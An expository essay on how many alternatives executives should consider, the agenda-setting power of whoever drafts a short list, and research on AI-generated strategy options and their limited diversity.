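Suppose again that proposals for the plant have a standard deviation of $10 million. Each new proposal takes $500,000 of staff time and delays the decision by a month, during which the plant loses $1 million, for a total cost of $1.5 million. If the proposals are independent and the committee can judge them perfectly, it should get four, because the fourth adds $1.8 million and the fifth would add only $1.3 million.

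Now suppose the proposals are correlated at 0.5, and the committee's estimates of how they differ have a correlation of 0.7 with the true differences. Each correction multiplies the gain by about 0.7, so together they halve it. The second proposal still adds $2.8 million, but the third adds only $1.4 million, so the committee should stop at two. It should skip the second proposal only if that proposal cost more than $2.8 million, or if the first came from someone with expertise in this kind of decision.

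If proposals arrive one at a time, the committee can also consider how good the best one so far is. Assuming independent proposals and perfect judgment again, one more proposal adds $4 million on average if the best so far is only average, but about $0.8 million if the best is already worth $10 million more than average. If each search costs $1.5 million, the committee should accept the first proposal worth at least $6.7 million more than average. About one in four proposals is that good, so the committee would look at four on average.

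That is satisficing, with a standard based on the cost of search. It works as long as there are more proposals to find and they don't get worse. Simon's objection still applies, because executives rarely know the average or spread of the proposals they haven't seen.

A committee needs at least two proposals to make even a rough guess at how widely proposals vary in value. Two independent proposals differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, so a gap of $11 million suggests a standard deviation of about $10 million. This guess could easily be off by half or more, and it will be too low if the two proposals are versions of the same idea.

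## How much power does the drafter of a short list have?

A drafter can have a lot of power even over an executive who judges every option correctly, if the executive sees only the listed options. Requiring a longer list reduces that power only when the drafter runs out of weak options to add, while one good alternative from somebody else reduces it immediately.

### Six options for the plant

Suppose the manufacturer could do six things with its loss-making plant. The operations director drafts the list and knows about all six. The chief executive chooses and wants whatever is best for the company. The director would also like to keep a large plant to run. The table gives the value of each option to both of them, compared with leaving the plant as it is, which is worth 0 to each.

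| Option | Value to the executive | Value to the drafter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 9 |
| E | 1 | 2 |
| F | −2 | 10 |

The executive doesn't know which options exist but can tell exactly what each listed option is worth. The executive then picks the best one, or keeps the status quo if that is better.

A drafter who has to show only one option will show D, because the executive would reject F, the option the drafter prefers. The executive correctly judges that D is better than the status quo and approves it. The company gets 2, when it could have had 9 from an option the executive didn't see.

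Now suppose the company requires at least two options, or three. The drafter adds E, then F, and the executive still chooses D.

| Options required | What the drafter shows | What the executive chooses | Value to the executive | Value to the drafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | D | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | D, E | D | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | D, E, F | D | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | C, D, E, F | C | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | B, C, D, E, F | B | 7 | 3 |
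| 6 | All six | A | 9 | 1 |

The result does not change until the quota reaches four, because the executive ranks only two options below D and the drafter has already used both.

Suppose instead that the drafter shows only D, and the finance director adds B. The executive chooses B and gets 7 at once, as much as with a quota of five. The drafter could prevent this choice only by revealing A, which the drafter likes even less than B.

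The right quota depends on how many weak options the drafter has, which the executive can't see. If there were ten options like E, a quota of ten would still produce D. An independent alternative, from someone who neither saw nor relied on the drafter's list, helps if it is better for the executive than D, however many weak options the drafter has. If the finance director had suggested E, though, the executive would still have chosen D.

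Even a random suggestion would help. If the finance director picked one of the six options at random, the executive would get 9, 7 or 5 from A, B or C, and would otherwise fall back on D. The average is 4.5, more than twice what a quota of three gives the executive and almost as much as a quota of four does. A finance director who uses the operations director's forecasts will probably do worse than a random pick, for the same reason that closely correlated options add little to a list.

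### What if the drafter is less selfish?

A short list does no harm when the drafter wants exactly what the executive wants. The drafter will show A, and the executive will get 9 even if A is the only option listed.

Caring somewhat about the company may not change which option the drafter shows. Suppose the drafter scores each option by adding 90 percent of the executive's value to their own. D then scores 10.8, C 10.5, B 9.3 and A 9.1, so the drafter still shows D. The drafter switches to C only when the weight on the executive's value passes 100 percent, and to A only when it passes 125 percent.

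Those numbers reflect an unusually sharp conflict, because the executive and the drafter rank A, B, C and D in opposite orders. Suppose instead that an option's value to the executive is unrelated to its value to the drafter, and that the executive's values follow a bell curve centered on the status quo. The best of six options is then worth an average of 1.27 standard deviations more than the status quo to the executive. If the drafter shows only their own favorite among the options the executive would accept, the executive gains about 0.79. That is less than the best option would give, but still nearly twice the 0.40 the executive could expect from a single proposal chosen at random, because even a selfish drafter who wants approval filters out options the executive would reject.

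Drafters also leave options out through habit or ignorance. A director who shares the executive's aims but has spent a career running plants may never think of A or B, perhaps because both involve selling. The executive then gets C, worth 5. A quota might work better on this director than on a selfish one, because it gives a reason to keep looking and this director has no wish to hide what turns up. But a director who looks in the usual places will probably find D and E rather than A or B.

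### Deciding what to decide

In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, Schattschneider (1957) called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". He was writing about national politics, where countless conflicts are possible but only a few become important. Whoever chooses those few also affects who ends up on which side, and so who wins.

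Something similar can happen in an executive committee. The finance director may disagree with everyone else when the question is whether to close the plant, but if the question is whether to sell it or retool it, the finance and personnel directors may both prefer a sale to a buyer who keeps the staff. The six-option example leaves this out because only one person is choosing.

Schattschneider offered his argument as a way of looking at politics and said that a point of view can't be proved. "Supreme" is also too strong for the drafter of a list. The drafter in the example doesn't influence the executive's judgment or right to decide, and loses as soon as someone else suggests B.

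Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, criticized researchers who looked for power only by studying who won particular decisions. They noted that people can also use power to keep an issue from coming up, and that when they do this most successfully, no specific decision shows it. The plant committee's minutes would record one proposal, no disagreement and a sensible approval, so a researcher reading them would have no reason to suspect that anyone had left out A.

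They also described people who dominate without realizing it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged their position. This fits the director who has never thought of selling. The executive loses as much from an innocent omission as from a deliberate one, although the two may need different remedies.

A year later, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) defined power more narrowly. A has power over B only if they want different things and B gives in for fear of a penalty. By that definition the drafter has no power over the executive, since the drafter doesn't threaten anyone. The drafter can still control the agenda by leaving out an option, which is closer to what Bachrach and Baratz call manipulation, in which the person affected loses the choice altogether.

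### Refusing proposals that are good enough

A drafter who runs out of weak options can invent more. Delaying D by a year might produce a version worth 1 to the executive, and two other timetables might produce two more. The drafter can then meet a quota of six with D, its three variants, E and F, without showing A, B or C.

Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, analyze how someone in charge should deal with this kind of problem. In their model, a principal decides in advance which kinds of project to permit, and an agent then chooses the permitted project that suits the agent best. The principal can check what the chosen project is worth but can't see which others were available.

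In a 2008 version of the paper, Armstrong and Vickers consider requiring the agent to reveal every project. A principal who knew that there were exactly two projects, and could inspect both for free, could demand to see both and choose the better one. This stops working if the principal doesn't know how many projects there are or if the agent can make up extra ones. For example, a firm that wants permission for one merger could construct a second that is slightly worse for both its profits and its customers.

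Their main result is that the principal should refuse some projects that are better than nothing. Suppose, for example, that the agent has two projects, each equally likely to be modest or a pet project. A modest project is worth 1 to the principal and 0.5 to the agent, while a pet project is worth 0.1 to the principal and 0.9 to the agent. If the principal permits both types, the agent chooses a pet project whenever at least one is available, which happens three-quarters of the time, and the principal gets 0.325 on average. If the principal permits only modest projects, the average rises to 0.75. But a quarter of the time the agent has only pet projects, and the principal then turns down something worth 0.1.

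More generally, Armstrong and Vickers show that the principal should forbid some good projects whenever the agent sometimes has a choice. If the principal cares only about their own payoff, and it is unrelated to the agent's, they should also set a stricter standard for projects the agent values more. In one version of the model, projects are worth anything from −1 to 1 to the principal and from 0 to 1 to the agent, with all values equally likely, and the agent has four projects on average. The principal should then allow a project worth nothing to the agent if it is worth more than 0 to the principal. A project worth 0.5 to the agent must be worth at least a third to the principal, and one worth 1 to the agent must be worth at least a half.

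The authors started with a question about mergers. A firm with two possible mergers will propose the more profitable one, even if the other would be better for the economy as a whole. A regulator who blocks any merger that hurts consumers may push the firm toward the better merger. But if the profitable merger is the only one possible, the regulator may block a merger that would have done more good than harm.

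The plant's executive could use the same method by announcing that any proposal must be worth at least 5. The drafter would then show C. With a minimum of 7 the drafter would show B, and with a minimum of 9, A. But an executive who doesn't know which options are available might set the minimum at 10 and get nothing.

The executive also has to stick to the announced minimum. If the drafter shows D anyway and says there is nothing else, approving D gives the executive 2 and refusing it gives 0. A drafter who expects the executive to give in will ignore the minimum. Armstrong and Vickers assume the principal can commit to the rule. A company may find that difficult when a plant is losing money every month.

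Their model still has a practical implication for companies that approve every project expected to earn more than the cost of capital. That rule lets managers propose whichever acceptable project they like best, even though it seems sensible for each project taken alone.

Armstrong and Vickers also study an agent who must put effort into finding projects. A strict standard makes this agent search less, because fewer projects would be permitted. The principal may then do better by permitting some slightly harmful projects to encourage the agent to search.

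### Executives who are too busy to look

Executives who know the options don't depend on the drafter's list, but learning the options takes time. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

In their model, a principal and an agent can each put effort into learning what several projects are worth. Each learns either everything or nothing, and more effort raises the chance of learning everything. Before they investigate, the projects all look the same, and some are bad enough that picking one at random would be worse than doing nothing. The person without formal authority then chooses which projects to report on.

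A principal who has learned the projects' values picks the best one. Without that information, the principal approves the agent's proposal because, in the model, the agent's favorite project is usually worth something to the principal too. The agent then controls the result, even though the principal can still reject the proposal.

In the plant example, the drafter's favorite is F, which would harm the executive, so that assumption fails. Aghion and Tirole mention a similar case, in which a principal who can check the agent's reports can refuse to approve anything until the agent provides evidence that rules out the harmful project. This would protect the plant's executive from F, but it wouldn't reveal A.

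The model implies that agents gain real authority when their superiors are overloaded or must decide quickly. The executive committee that Bower studied, which almost never rejected a project once middle managers supported it, may have been in this position. Pettigrew's gatekeeper, who filtered what others heard about computers, is another plausible case. Aghion and Tirole thought their predictions fit what people commonly observe, but said conclusive evidence would require more thorough studies.

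In this model, executives don't always benefit from investigating more, because the drafter has less reason to look for good projects if the executive is likely to overrule the result. In a simple version, suppose the best project is worth 10 to the executive, and the drafter's chance of learning what the projects are worth is 100 percent minus the executive's chance. The table shows the executive's expected gain, before subtracting anything for the executive's own effort.

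| Executive's chance of learning the values | Drafter's favorite worth 9 to the executive | Drafter's favorite worth 5 to the executive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.00 | 5.00 |
| 20% | 7.76 | 5.20 |
| 50% | 7.25 | 6.25 |

Checking the drafter's work helps the executive when their aims differ enough, but when they want nearly the same thing, a moderate amount of checking makes the executive worse off because the drafter stops trying. An executive therefore needs some idea of how far the drafter's aims differ from the company's before deciding how closely to supervise.

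Drafters may also be less open when someone else has the formal authority to decide. Aghion and Tirole find that an agent whose aims are very different from the principal's may withhold information that would make the principal's own investigation easier, because a better-informed principal is more likely to overrule the agent. An agent who has the right to decide doesn't have this reason for secrecy.

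### When the drafter also does the evaluation

The plant's executive could judge every option correctly, but real executives often rely on the drafter's figures. If the executive trusts the drafter completely, the drafter could get F approved by claiming it is worth 3, leaving the company worse off than if it had done nothing. The drafter could also defeat the finance director's suggestion by claiming that B is worth only 1, so an independently proposed alternative also needs an independent evaluation.

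A sensible executive would allow for the drafter's motives. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models a decision maker who does this. The adviser knows what each project is worth, while the decision maker knows only the possible values and their probabilities. They agree on which project is best and differ only over doing nothing, which has some value to the decision maker but none to the adviser.

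In their example, project 1 is worth either 1 or 7 and project 2 is worth either 4 or 6, with equal chances. Suppose doing nothing is worth 5.2 to the decision maker, and the adviser always recommends the better project. If the adviser recommends project 1, it must be worth 7. The adviser recommends project 2 whenever project 1 is worth 1, so a recommended project 2 is worth 5 on average. The decision maker would therefore accept project 1 if it were recommended, but reject project 2.

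Knowing this, the adviser has a reason to recommend project 1 even when it is worse. Che and colleagues calculate a stable outcome in which the decision maker always accepts project 1 and accepts project 2 a quarter of the time. When project 1 is worth 1 and project 2 is worth 4, the adviser recommends project 1 a third of the time, although both the adviser and the decision maker would prefer project 2. Che and colleagues call this pandering. The adviser favors the project that looks better once recommended, even though project 2 is worth more on average.

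A better status quo can leave the decision maker worse off because the adviser panders. When doing nothing is worth 5 or less, the adviser can recommend honestly and the decision maker gets 6 on average. When it is worth 5.2, the average falls to 5.75. Above 5.5, no recommendation convinces the decision maker, who always does nothing.

A decision maker in this situation would do better to let the adviser decide, which in the example would raise the average back to 6. But this holds only if the adviser wants the same project as the decision maker. The plant's drafter would choose F if allowed to decide.

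Che and colleagues point out that pandering would disappear if the decision maker could see what a recommended project was worth, as the principal can in Armstrong and Vickers's model. Checking the drafter's figures would therefore prevent pandering, but an executive who checked every figure for D would still not learn about A.

### What keeps drafters in check

The executive's right to reject a proposal limits the drafter even when the executive never uses it. In the plant example, this right forces the drafter to offer D instead of F, which leaves the drafter 1 worse off and the executive 4 better off.

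In their 1963 paper, Bachrach and Baratz call this the "rule of anticipated reactions", a term from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. If a president sends Congress only bills that it is likely to pass, the fact that they all pass doesn't show that the president has power over Congress. Bachrach and Baratz had made a similar argument in 1962 about Robert Dahl's study of local politics in New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl thought that a citizens' commission had almost no power because it didn't veto the mayor's proposals. They replied that the commission might have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would dislike.

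The same doubt applies to the high approval rate that Bower found. We could judge a drafter's power better if we knew which options the drafter dropped, and whether the drafter or the executive would have liked them.

A good status quo also limits the drafter. If leaving the plant alone were worth 4 to the executive, the executive would reject D and the drafter would have to show C. If it were worth −3 because losses were growing, the drafter could get F accepted by showing it alone. Drafters can therefore gain from an emergency, or from making the status quo seem worse than it is. In this emergency, a quota of two would be enough to help, because the executive prefers every other option to F and the drafter would have to settle for D.

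Executives can also send a proposal back and ask for a better one. If rejecting D means losing it for good, the drafter will return with C, which the drafter prefers to leaving the plant alone. But the executive doesn't know that C exists. If the executive expects the drafter to return with either something worth 5 or nothing, rejecting D is worthwhile only if the chance of getting the better proposal is above 40 percent. If D stays available, the executive risks nothing by asking, but the drafter can say that the search found nothing and wait for the executive to approve D.

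The threat of replacement works best when the executive is likely to discover what the drafter left out. The drafter loses 8 by showing A instead of D. If the executive has a one-in-ten chance of discovering that A was left out, the penalty must exceed 80 for the drafter to do better by showing A. Losing a career might be that bad, but a consultant who risks only one contract might still leave A out. Replacing the operations director with another who also wants a large plant would probably lead to the same list.

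Executives can learn from experience which drafters make bad forecasts, but they are less likely to discover which options a drafter left out. D will turn out to be worth 2, as the executive expected, and Nutt would count it as a success if the company keeps using it. The executive may learn about A only if a competitor with a similar plant tries it.

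## What do executives get when AI drafts the alternatives?

An executive who asks an AI system for alternatives can have dozens within minutes, and experiments with product ideas suggest that many will be good. But unless someone takes steps to vary them, they will tend to resemble one another and the lists other people get. It is unclear how often executives use AI this way, because most surveys cover how they feel about AI or whether they use it at all, not whether they have it draft alternatives.

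### Comfort, use and drafting

In the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), 64 percent of chief executives said they were comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input. IBM, which sells AI systems and consulting, and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders between February and April 2026.

"Input" could mean a sales forecast, a summary of a competitor's annual report or a complete list of alternatives. IBM (2026) also used weaker wording in its press release, where it said nearly two-thirds were comfortable using AI to "help inform" such decisions. An executive could easily accept that and still not want to base a merger on AI output. IBM presents the 64 percent as a big change from 2025, but the earlier question was different. In 2025, 62 percent of chief executives called generative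 AI too risky for their core business functions, and the same person could answer yes to both questions.

The figure was much lower when EY-Parthenon (2026), a strategy consulting business, asked about organizations. Only about a third of respondents said their organization would trust AI inputs to support decisions in areas such as pricing.

Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026) comes closer to measuring use. Capgemini, which sells AI services, surveyed 500 senior executives in August and September 2025, most at companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue. Seventeen percent used AI as standard practice at several stages of strategic decisions, and another 42 percent used it in isolated cases. Seven percent used it in all their group meetings.

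Much of this use had little to do with alternatives. Only 29 percent of the executives used AI mainly to extend or challenge their strategic thinking, and most of the others used it for research or help with emails, notes and documents. Capgemini also defined AI so broadly that a finance chief whose dashboard predicts quarterly earnings would count as a user, even though such a dashboard doesn't generate alternatives.

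Capgemini asked executives whether they agreed that AI would soon handle most top-level decision making, with human leaders choosing from the options it proposed. But Capgemini published the answers only as part of a combined measure of how much each executive's role would change.

The executives expected active use to rise from 17 to 38 percent within three years, but forecasts like this deserve some caution. In 2024, nearly half of the chief executives in IBM's survey expected advanced AI to be mainly driving growth by 2026, but in 2026 only 10 percent said it was.

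Most executives seem to spend little time using AI. *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper by academic researchers, reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter didn't use it at all. An hour and a half is enough time to draft several lists of alternatives, but executives could just as easily be using AI for email.

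Figures for boards' use of AI differ widely. For *Board use of AI* (2026), Deloitte, which sells auditing and consulting, and the Society for Corporate Governance surveyed corporate secretaries, in-house lawyers and other governance staff, rather than directors, at 92 public and 14 private companies. Of the 61 people at public companies who answered the question, 7 percent (about four people) said their board had used AI for strategy in the previous six months, and 72 percent were unsure. OnBoard (2026), which sells software for board meetings, reported that 92 percent of directors used AI for board work. Both figures could be right, since directors may not tell the corporate secretary when they use AI at home, and "board work" includes summarizing papers.

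Two board chairs have described using AI to draft options. Capgemini retells the case of Juho, the chair of a Finnish company, who used ChatGPT during board meetings to generate alternatives to management's proposals. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward Thinking Boards Are Using AI* describes a Swiss chair who ran his board papers through ChatGPT before meetings to get questions and options for discussion. Both cases come from focus groups with more than 50 board leaders. According to *How Pioneering Boards Are Using AI*, which reported on the groups, most board members shied away from using AI to improve the board's performance.

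Chief executives rarely say in public that they use AI to draft alternatives. *AI for CEOs* (Barton, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), written for Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice to chief executives, reviewed public statements by 15 prominent chief executives. It found six common uses of AI, including learning about a new subject, preparing for conversations and testing an argument, but drafting alternatives was not among them.

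AI use may be more common one level below the senior committee. Richard Goff, chief procurement officer at Willis Towers Watson, told Capgemini that executives there used AI individually or through their support teams, and that it was great for preparing materials for senior committees. A committee that receives such materials may not know that AI helped write its list of alternatives. Capgemini cites a survey by the software company SAP in which 54 percent of senior leaders admitted hiding their use of AI.

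### Which strategies AI systems prefer

Many strategy questions have two opposing answers, such as charging less than competitors or offering something they don't. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, tested which answers large language models tend to give. These models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting what comes next in huge amounts of text.

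The researchers used seven of these choices, which they call tensions:

- exploring new markets or getting more out of the existing business
- centralizing or decentralizing authority
- short-term or long-term results
- competing or collaborating with other firms
- radical or incremental innovation
- differentiation (a distinctive product at a higher price) or commoditization (a standard product at a low price)
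- automation (replacing workers with technology) or augmentation (using technology to help them)

They put each choice to seven models 50 times: ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Mistral, and GPT-5 through OpenAI's API. ChatGPT also comes from OpenAI, so the seven were not completely separate sources.

The models favored the same side on most of the tensions, overwhelmingly recommending differentiation, augmentation and the long term. Romasanta and colleagues call this preference for fashionable answers "trendslop". The models disagreed substantially only on whether to explore new markets or exploit existing ones.

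They then tried to change the answers by varying the prompt, using only OpenAI's GPT-5. In more than 15,000 trials, they reversed the order of the options, told the model it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, or promised a reward for success. Nothing they tried lowered the share of biased answers on differentiation and augmentation by as much as 2 percent. Answers on the other five tensions moved by 22 percent on average, sometimes toward the usual preference and sometimes away from it. Reversing the order of the options accounted for most of that movement, making the preferred answer 19 percent less likely.

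In another 15,000 or more trials, Romasanta and colleagues varied the context by describing multinationals, startups, banks, hospitals and nonprofits, in anything from a passing mention to a detailed account. On average, context shifted the share of biased answers by 11 percent, again in either direction. They don't say whether they mean percentage points. If they do, and 90 percent of answers had favored differentiation, a reduction of that size would still leave 79 percent in favor.

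The first experiment tested seven models, but the evidence that better prompts and more context don't help comes from only one of them. Rogelberg's Fortune article, *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (2026), made the tests sound broader than they were by saying that the researchers tested seven models across 15,000 simulations.

These experiments show more clearly that the models had stable preferences than that those preferences were wrong. Romasanta and colleagues treat an even split as neutral, but someone who knows nothing about a company might reasonably advise it to think long term every time. The article also gives no results for human managers or consultants, who might have had the same preferences.

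The trials with context are more worrying, because good advice should depend on the company, but knowing that a company is a bank or a startup doesn't settle whether it should compete on price. A harder test would describe a company that clearly should compete on price, such as a retailer with much lower costs than its rivals, and check whether the model still recommended differentiation. Romasanta and colleagues cite Walmart and Costco as companies that succeeded with low costs.

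The sensitivity to order is harder to defend, because the merits of two strategies don't depend on which is listed first. An executive who asks a model to choose between closing a plant and selling it should at least ask again with the order reversed.

None of this measures the range of options a model would draft. A model that picks differentiation over low prices 50 times out of 50 might still include a low-price strategy if asked for six strategies, or it might leave that strategy out. We can't tell which from a forced choice, because the researchers supplied both options. Romasanta and colleagues recommend using AI to expand the list of options and leaving the choice to people. They also suggest asking a model for the strongest case for a strategy it tends to reject.

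One of their results does apply to drafting alternatives. When they let ChatGPT answer without choosing a side, it often recommended both options. They call this the "hybrid trap", because a company that tries to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive may end up as neither. Combining options also shortens the list. If a model merges retooling the plant and sharing it with a partner into one plan, the committee gets one proposal to accept or reject instead of two to compare.

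### How varied are AI's ideas?

Researchers have studied range most directly with ideas for new products. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared people's ideas from a university product design course with ideas from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The ideas were for products that would appeal to college students and sell for less than $50.

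On average, potential customers were more likely to say they would buy the products AI proposed than the ones people proposed. The AI ideas were also seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth. To check whether the model was just better at writing sales pitches, the researchers had AI rewrite the human ideas in its own style, but this made no meaningful difference to how many people wanted to buy them. Potential customers did find the AI ideas slightly less novel.

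But the AI ideas were much more alike. Terwiesch and colleagues converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how far apart the embeddings were. They then applied several measures of diversity to data from three earlier studies. AI ideas were less diverse in all three, though the difference ranged from small to very large.

Newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, but still less varied than people's. Several techniques closed most of the remaining gap:

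- pooling ideas from different companies' models
- having the model work in steps
- giving it randomly chosen personas or design constraints
- having people identify unmet needs and AI propose solutions to them

Asking for more ideas also helped. As the number of AI ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, they covered more of the range of possible products and came close to matching people's coverage, though AI still had difficulty producing ideas in some areas that people had explored.

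No executive committee will read a thousand ideas, so a person or an AI system has to cut them to three or four, and whoever or whatever does so becomes the drafter. Mintzberg and colleagues found that this kind of screening was usually superficial and seemed to count against options nobody had used before. Executives could therefore see a narrow range of alternatives even when their company has generated a wide range of ideas.

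Higher average quality can make up for some similarity among ideas. By the earlier figures for correlated options, the best of ten closely related ideas is worth about one standard deviation less than the best of ten independent ones. AI ideas this similar would therefore have to be about one standard deviation better on average to match independent ones. This is a rough guide, because two ideas that read alike may sell very differently.

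Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, went further and got AI to produce more varied ideas than people did. They asked people and GPT-4o, another older OpenAI model, for fitness product ideas. Each person and each AI session gave ten ideas, one at a time, with the AI's earlier ideas kept in the conversation.

Deng and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a language model's ideas tend to be similar. The first is that the model blends what millions of people have written, so a hundred fresh sessions tend to start with similar ideas. People start with different ideas because they know different things. For example, a birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that follows seasonal migration, and a software engineer might turn workouts into a game. The second reason is fixation, which people also suffer from. Early ideas constrain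 later ones, so if the first idea in a session is a device that tracks progress, many of the next nine may track progress too.

Each cause has its own remedy. To make the sessions start in different places, the researchers told the model to answer as various ordinary people, such as a college student who loves Zumba. The sessions then differed more from one another, but fixation within each session got worse because the model kept returning to its persona's interests. To reduce fixation, they had the model write short titles for its ideas, revise the titles to be more different, and only then write out the ideas in full. Using both methods together produced the most varied ideas, more varied than people's. Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, to check that the conclusions didn't depend on GPT-4o.

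A manager who asks a chatbot for ten options in one conversation uses neither remedy. Telling the chatbot to think like Steve Jobs may not help much either. Deng and colleagues expected famous innovators to make poor personas because people often write about them together, which would lead the model to give similar ideas for each.

They also argue that embeddings exaggerate how much more varied people's ideas are than AI's. In one of their examples, two people suggested, in different words, eating more fruit, and their ideas had a similarity score of only 0.37. An AI's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope scored 0.71, mainly because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. Deng and colleagues instead sorted ideas into categories by meaning. The difference between their result and that of Terwiesch and colleagues may therefore come partly from the measure and partly from combining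 two methods that address different causes.

### Do different models have the same ideas?

Pooling answers from different companies' models won't help much if the models all give the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) reported that models tended to give similar answers to open-ended questions, both when one model answered repeatedly and when different models answered.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, used 100 of those questions to look for the stage of training at which answers become similar. They tested four freely available models, much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and collected 50 answers to each question after each main stage. The answers were already very similar after the first stage of fine-tuning, in which a model learns to follow instructions. Later stages, in which developers reward answers that people prefer or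 that are correct, made them only slightly more similar.

The average similarity for most questions was above 0.7. That is close to the score for the kettlebell and the jump rope, so it doesn't prove that the ideas were the same. In another test, which doesn't depend on such scores, Fortier and colleagues trained a model on a small set of examples and asked it for 100 metaphors about time. The most common comparison was with a river, although none of the added training examples mentioned one.

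Fortier and colleagues then tried to change the model's most common metaphor. When they added a single example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48 percent of its answers. The model began to use an implausible metaphor only after they added five to seven copies of it. But a single example of a metaphor the model already tended to use made that metaphor much more common. They conclude that the preferences come from the original training text, and that later training reveals and strengthens them.

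This fits Romasanta and colleagues' explanation of trendslop, which is that models learn positive associations with words such as "differentiation" from writing about business. However, they didn't test that explanation, and evidence about metaphors may not apply to strategy. If the explanation is right, models from different companies will probably share some preferences, because their developers train them on much of the same text. Switching suppliers might then add less variety than an executive would hope.

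In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used tasks somewhat closer to what executives do. They wrote 81 short briefs, 26 asking for strategies and the rest for products, services or procedures. They combined these with 25 prompts, many based on methods such as brainstorming and design thinking, and gave them to five models from different developers. Each model averaged between 10 and 20 ideas per list.

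Simple changes to the prompt made the ideas more original, but the five models' ideas remained similar. Qwen, a Chinese model, moved furthest from standard answers but produced the least varied lists. An executive could get ten surprising proposals from such a model that all differ from the standard answers in the same way.

Terwiesch and colleagues found that pooling models increased diversity. This can happen even when two models share most of their most frequent answers, because each can still contribute a few that the other doesn't. A second model is therefore worth trying, but it would probably add much less than a second person with different experience.

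### From product ideas to strategy

Product ideas are convenient to study because there are thousands of possible fitness products, anyone can suggest one, and researchers can ask customers what they would buy. But a company with a loss-making plant may have only six realistic options, and no customer survey will show which is best.

The best of those options may also depend on something nobody has written down. A finance director may know that a neighboring company is looking for space, or that the plant's largest customer would pay to keep it open. An AI system can suggest selling the plant or approaching customers, which may be enough to remind someone of these facts, but it can't name the buyer without being given that information. Unwritten knowledge of this kind gave people no advantage in the product experiments, because the tasks needed only general knowledge. Companies can give an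 AI system their internal documents, but these will often come from the same department that drafted the original proposal.

The alternatives also depend on how executives define the problem. If the Ohio claims department had asked an AI system for 50 ways to process claims faster, it would probably have received 50, none of them the change in the law that it needed. Its staff might have done much better by describing the growing backlog and asking what could explain it. Experiments in which the researchers write the brief can't show how often managers would ask the better question.

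In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) used material from a startup accelerator and a startup competition, and concluded that language models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. That supports the finding that AI's suggestions are good individually, but it doesn't show how much a set of them would differ from one another.

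*Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions* (Doshi, Bell, Mirzayev and Vanneste, 2025) compared how language models and human experts ranked 60 business models in each of two studies. Single AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but combining many evaluations from different language models, roles and prompts produced rankings that tended to resemble the experts'. This is encouraging for a company that wants a second opinion on a list of options, though the experts may themselves be wrong, particularly about strategic decisions, where they seldom get clear feedback.

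Both papers, like most of the work on diversity, used models that developers have since replaced with much more capable ones. Newer models are likely to write better proposals. They may also write more varied ones, as the trend that Terwiesch and colleagues found suggests, but this is less certain. Romasanta and colleagues warn that any upgrade can change a model's preferences without notice to its users.

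### More alternatives, or one source instead of several?

AI could end the shortage of alternatives. Terwiesch and colleagues cite standard estimates that an idea costs a company tens to hundreds of dollars, including meeting time, travel and overhead. AI brings the cost of one more idea close to zero. It can also help develop ideas, which is more expensive, and that expense probably kept the organizations in Mintzberg's study from completing a second design. If an AI system can produce a budget, a timetable and a list of risks for each of three designs in an afternoon, it removes much of that obstacle.

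Expense was not the main reason executives considered few alternatives in most of Nutt's cases, though, and making alternatives cheaper doesn't remove a manager's commitment to a first idea or wish to look decisive. AI may make it safer to look for an alternative, since a manager can privately ask a chatbot for a rival to the chief executive's plan rather than risk raising one in a meeting. Barton and colleagues suggest that AI can point out risks that advisers are too polite to mention, but they warn that a flattering AI system can make an executive's own view look like evidence.

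The danger is that people will stop thinking of alternatives themselves. Suppose four managers help to draft the options for the plant, and each has a 30 percent chance of thinking of the best one. If they think independently, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one of them will think of it. If an AI system has a 60 percent chance of listing the best option, each manager who uses it is twice as likely to have that option as when working alone. But if all four get the same list and add nothing, the committee's chance of seeing the best option falls from 76 to 60 percent.

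| How the four managers work | Chance that the best option is on the committee's list |
|---|---|
| Each thinks independently, without AI | 76% |
| All use the same AI list and add nothing | 60% |
| All use the same AI list and add their own ideas | 90% |
| Each gets an independent AI list and adds nothing | 97% |

The difference between 60 and 97 percent depends entirely on whether the AI lists are independent. Deng and colleagues describe fresh sessions that keep returning to the same needs and products, so those lists are closer to the second row. Their varied personas and step-by-step prompts move the lists toward the last row, but probably not all the way, because the sessions still use the same model. Adding managers' own ideas to a single AI list gives most of the benefit without special prompting, as long as the managers think of their ideas before reading the AI's.

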